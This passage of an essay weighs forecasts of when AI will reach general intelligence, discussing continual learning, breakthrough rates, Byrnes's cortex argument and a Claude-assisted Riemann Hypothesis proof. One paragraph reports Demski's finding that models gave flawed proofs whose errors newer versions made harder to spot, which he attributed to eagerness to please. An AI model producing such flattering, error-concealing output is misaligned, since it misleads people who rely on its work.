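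| Not making up facts | GPT-5 did so on over 30% of a set of hard questions, Claude models far less often | Ordinary research |
| Long-term memory storage | Zero for GPT-4 and GPT-5 | A standard breakthrough |

Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

In *Continual Learning*, machine-learning researcher Christian Henning starts from the same score of zero for long-term memory storage and concludes that any confident date for AGI is an illusion. Forecasters can extrapolate progress in language and vision because models have been improving at both. He thinks nobody can predict when long-term memory storage will arrive, because it has shown no partial progress.

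Khoja and Henning disagree first about what a predicted date can be based on. Henning thinks it has to be based on a trend in the missing ability itself. Khoja and Hiscott instead compare continual learning with problems that researchers have already solved. They reason that if it is about as hard as the step to reasoning models, it should take about as long. But they chose this comparison before anyone had solved continual learning, and they also say the timing for this gap is the most uncertain of all.

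The two sides also interpret the zero score differently. Henning takes it to mean that researchers have no idea how to approach the problem. Khoja and Hiscott point to the attention the problem is getting, and they quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in August 2025 that many ideas close to existing ones might work, such as updating a model's weights while it reads its context. A score can also stay at zero for years while researchers get closer to a solution. The Wrights, for example, made no powered flights before December 1903, although their gliders had improved every year.

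Finally, they may be talking about different components. Khoja and Hiscott treat long-term memory storage and continual learning as one gap, but Henning separates them. A home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week lacks memory. Researchers showed years ago that a network can learn to read from and write to an external store. Continual learning also requires the robot to get better at looking after plants. If Henning is right, a company could fix the memory score and still not supply what Patel found missing.

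Henning is right that the zero rules out extending a trend. That makes any date very uncertain, but a forecaster can still choose a hazard rate and admit that it is a guess. Khoja's two dates, the end of 2028 for a 50% chance and the end of 2030 for 80%, look too close together for a gap that he calls the most uncertain. With a constant hazard rate, a 50% chance by the end of 2028 would imply an 80% chance only by early 2033. To reach 80% by the end of 2030, the yearly chance of success has to roughly double after three years of failure. Such an increase is reasonable for engineering work that accumulates, but less so for a breakthrough of unknown difficulty, since long failure usually suggests that a problem is harder than people thought.

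Extrapolating the overall score could also be misleading. It rose 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, a pace that would take it to 95% in about September 2028, close to Khoja's median. But memory storage contributed nothing to that rise, and a model that still scored zero on it would reach only 90% even if it were perfect at the other nine abilities. The average may also understate the effect of a zero. Khoja and Hiscott write that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link, which would put GPT-5 much lower than 57%. Henning notes that another researcher, Fourati, has proposed replacing the plain average for a related reason.

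In an early test of their forecast that ordinary research would fix visual perception, failures of perception still caused most of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam thirteen months after the forecast.

### A list of breakthroughs beside a date

Khoja and Hiscott report that in August 2025 Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, named memory as a key missing capability. At the All-In Summit the next month, he said that AI still lacked continual learning, consistency and real creativity, that one or two more breakthroughs might be needed, and that AGI was five to ten years away. By October 2026, according to *The Free Press Journal*, he expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer".

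His range therefore moved from 2030–2035 to 2028–2029 in thirteen months. He uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he sets a high standard for creativity. For example, he has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity.

One objection is that the list of missing abilities doesn't support the dates, because someone could agree that AI lacks exactly these abilities and still expect AGI in 2060. To get from two missing breakthroughs to 2029, Hassabis also has to estimate how often breakthroughs arrive.

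In 2025, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski counted two big changes of direction in language models over four years: the training that turned them into chatbots in 2022 and the training that taught them to reason in 2024. If breakthroughs keep arriving about once every two years, and have to come one after another, the median wait is 1.4 years for one, 3.4 years for two and 7 years for four. Hassabis's latest dates are plausible if he is right that only one or two breakthroughs are missing.

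But a rate based on two events is very uncertain, and Demski picked those two because they had worked. Neither solved a problem that had been open since 1989. The list also can't explain why the dates moved. Hassabis may think that researchers have closed some of the gaps, or that AI will help close the rest faster, and a forecaster would need to know which before relying on the new date.

### Does fixing one flaw reveal another?

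Everyone discussed so far has assumed that the list of missing pieces is roughly complete, but other researchers rank different pieces first. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he called very fundamental. A month earlier Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder, had said on the same podcast that AGI was still a decade away and that the remaining problems were tractable but difficult. Poor generalization might explain why models can't learn from one remark, or it might be a separate gap that would remain in a model with a perfect memory.

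Demski discussed the question in 2025 with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whose earlier essay put the median date for AGI at about 2075. Demski gave roughly a 50% chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. He also admitted that his estimate depended on whom he had talked to last. His median was decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen and a few years away after talking to Daniel Kokotajlo.

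Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search, and people have found only a few. He cites models' poor results on truly novel tasks and their need for far more data than a person needs. He thinks a person who knew everything a model knows would surely connect facts from different fields in ways that models don't. In his view, children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then learn the word for it, whereas models copy the idea from people. He asks what justifies the belief that success on familiar tasks will carry over to novel ones.

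At a live debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen, an attendee named Mateusz compared Demski's position to a game of whack-a-mole. Benson-Tilsen names a flaw, Demski suggests a plausible fix, and Benson-Tilsen names another flaw. Mateusz said that after several rounds, Demski should expect flaws that nobody has named yet, and that confidence in an early date should rest on a general understanding of intelligence rather than a collection of fixes.

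Demski gave two replies. First, a company whose model fails at something can try again next month, whereas a single unsolved problem in AI safety might be fatal. Second, developers only need to develop the abilities that let AI take over AI research, and after that the AI can deal with the remaining problems.

The first reply shows that researchers can eventually get through the list, but not when, because every retry takes time and nobody knows how many flaws are left. The second is relevant to the date because it shortens the list. But it depends on knowing which abilities AI research requires, and continual learning could easily be one of them, since a researcher spends months learning which experiments tend to fail.

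Demski also considered whether models have one deep flaw instead of many small ones. He doubted it because in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on about as much language as a child hears, modified models had reached the level of GPT-2. Larger models also tend to learn more from the same data. The amount of data a model needs may therefore depend on its size and training, not on a missing idea. But GPT-2 could barely count, so matching it doesn't show that the same modifications would help a leading model learn a job as quickly as a person does.

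Some of the 2025 evidence is now out of date. Demski found that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a basic error, and that newer versions only made the error harder to spot. He suspected that models could reason but were too eager to please. OpenAI's computer-checkable proofs of October 2026 support his more hopeful reading. They also weaken Benson-Tilsen's claim about novel tasks, though he could answer that a new theorem built from known methods isn't a new idea.

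### The algorithm that nobody has found

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain might inform AI safety, thinks one large piece is missing. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack and will never acquire through more computing power or cleverer training. This is a version of the "secret sauce" view. His test for AGI is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow its revenue to a billion dollars a year with no human help.

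His evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, repeated about a hundred million times, whose design must be simple enough to fit in the genome. The same kind of brain that evolved on the savannah later invented farming, computers and rockets without being redesigned for each job. He notes that dozens of theories of how the cortex works disagree with one another, and that simulations based on them do nothing useful. If one of them were correct and complete, researchers could use it to write a program that does everything a cortex does.

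Byrnes thinks AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away (about 2030 to 2050), but adds "who knows". He is much more definite about what happens next. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he expects it to need only 0 to 30 person-years more work to become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in nearly every field. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario where the same progress takes millions of person-years. He also guesses that training such a system from scratch would take about one gaming graphics card, which would allow tens of thousands of groups worldwide to attempt it.

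He describes the missing component only as "something the cortex does", gives a twenty-year range for its arrival, and doesn't predict who will find it. The cortex shows that a solution exists, as birds did for flight, but people had watched birds for thousands of years before the first powered airplane flew in 1903.

Byrnes associates the main objection with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects gradual progress. As Byrnes puts it, if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, "then someone would have already found it". A gradualist would add that the first version of a new method usually works badly, and that the world gets years of warning as investors notice it and many teams improve it. Patel applies this reasoning to continual learning. He expects one company to make a partial advance and others to build on it, as happened with learning from context after GPT-3 in 2020.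 In December 2025 he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where they would make a lot of money, but he offers exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, the first version of Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These are weak comparisons, because no industry was spending billions of dollars a year looking for a better suitcase. His cortex argument is stronger, because neuroscientists have spent decades and billions of dollars on the cortex and failed to find its algorithm. But their failure is also a reason to doubt that the algorithm is simple, or that researchers who had part of it would need so little work to finish it.

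### A target that everyone could name

In June 2025, Byrnes also cited the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize and the promise of eternal fame. He wrote that it might just be hard, and that even billions of dollars might not have been enough to get it proved. A proof might still turn out to be elegant in hindsight, and he thought the same might be true of the core of intelligence.

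The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the places where it equals zero) govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Some of the zeros are well understood, and the rest lie in a strip of width 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann thought it very probable that the zeros in the strip all lie exactly on the line down its middle, and from then on mathematicians knew that the missing piece was a proof.

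On 20 November 2026, seventeen months after Byrnes's essay, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were correct.

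Hardly anyone had dated it well.

| Forecast | When made | Date predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | July 2026 | 2040s |
| Terence Tao, mathematician | October 2026 | 2050 |
| Metaculus | A few days before the announcement | 2035 |

The July figure comes from Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, and the others from Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*. Mowshowitz warns that many people on Metaculus don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026. Claude did no better, answering 0.05% when somebody asked it for the chance of success within a 40-day window.

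A median of 2035 wasn't absurd. With a constant hazard rate, it implies about an 8% chance in the first year, and things with an 8% chance do happen. But in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at a dinner the night before the announcement whether an AI proof was still several years away, and replying that nobody should be sure of such things any more. There had been a warning, since AI had already proved that no zero lies more than 3/8 from the middle line, when the width of the strip alone allows almost 1/2. Häggström mentions that OpenAI's October manuscripts included one on this weaker form of the hypothesis. Metaculus moved in the right direction between July and November, but by far too little.

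Alpöge's proof would have been just as hard to predict. In May 2026, Howlett reported in *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* that hardly anyone was working on the problem. Alpöge's timeline, which Mowshowitz summarises, begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the finished proof six weeks later, on 16 November. OpenAI, a rival company, supplied the first step, much as makers of scientific instruments supplied Swan's vacuum pump.

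These facts strongly support Byrnes's narrow point. People can know exactly what they lack for 167 years and still misjudge the date a few days before it arrives. The facts give less support to his reply to Christiano, because the gradualist argument concerns targets that many well-funded teams are pursuing, and almost nobody was pursuing this one. The problem was solved quickly once a company with a great deal of computing power had a person seriously working on it. A defender of Christiano could say that this is what should happen when money finally reaches a neglected problem, although Anthropic had spent its money on general AI, not on prime numbers.

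It remains unclear whether the proof is simple in hindsight. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta Magazine* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, which doesn't sound like one overlooked trick (Torres, 2026, *No. 035*). But on 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Rubinstein's attempt at a readable account is 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

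The example of the Riemann hypothesis also doesn't show when the missing piece of AI will be found. The hypothesis fits in one sentence and a computer can check whether a proof is correct, but researchers have no agreed definition of "the core of intelligence" or of human-level continual learning. Testing whether a model improves over six months in a job may take six months, so researchers can't test thousands of attempts as quickly as they can check proofs.

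Häggström discusses the suggestion that the hypothesis was easier than people expected. Nate Soares, who warns about the dangers of advanced AI, accepted this and replied that finding far more efficient AI algorithms may also be easier than expected. His reply is a fair reason to give earlier dates more probability in a forecast. It applies best to algorithms that researchers can test with little compute, which would include Byrnes's if it really runs on a single graphics card.

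How much Alpöge contributed matters because it affects who might find the next piece. Byrnes expected people to discover a new kind of AI, with language models as useful research tools, like software libraries or a search engine. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that a brilliant mathematician guided the work and that current AI couldn't have done it alone. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) is unsure how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill and how much reflects better models and more computing power, but assumes it was some of both. In a statement Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he brought two ideas together and chose the setting for them, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This suggests that Claude contributed more than the kind of research tool Byrnes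 expected.
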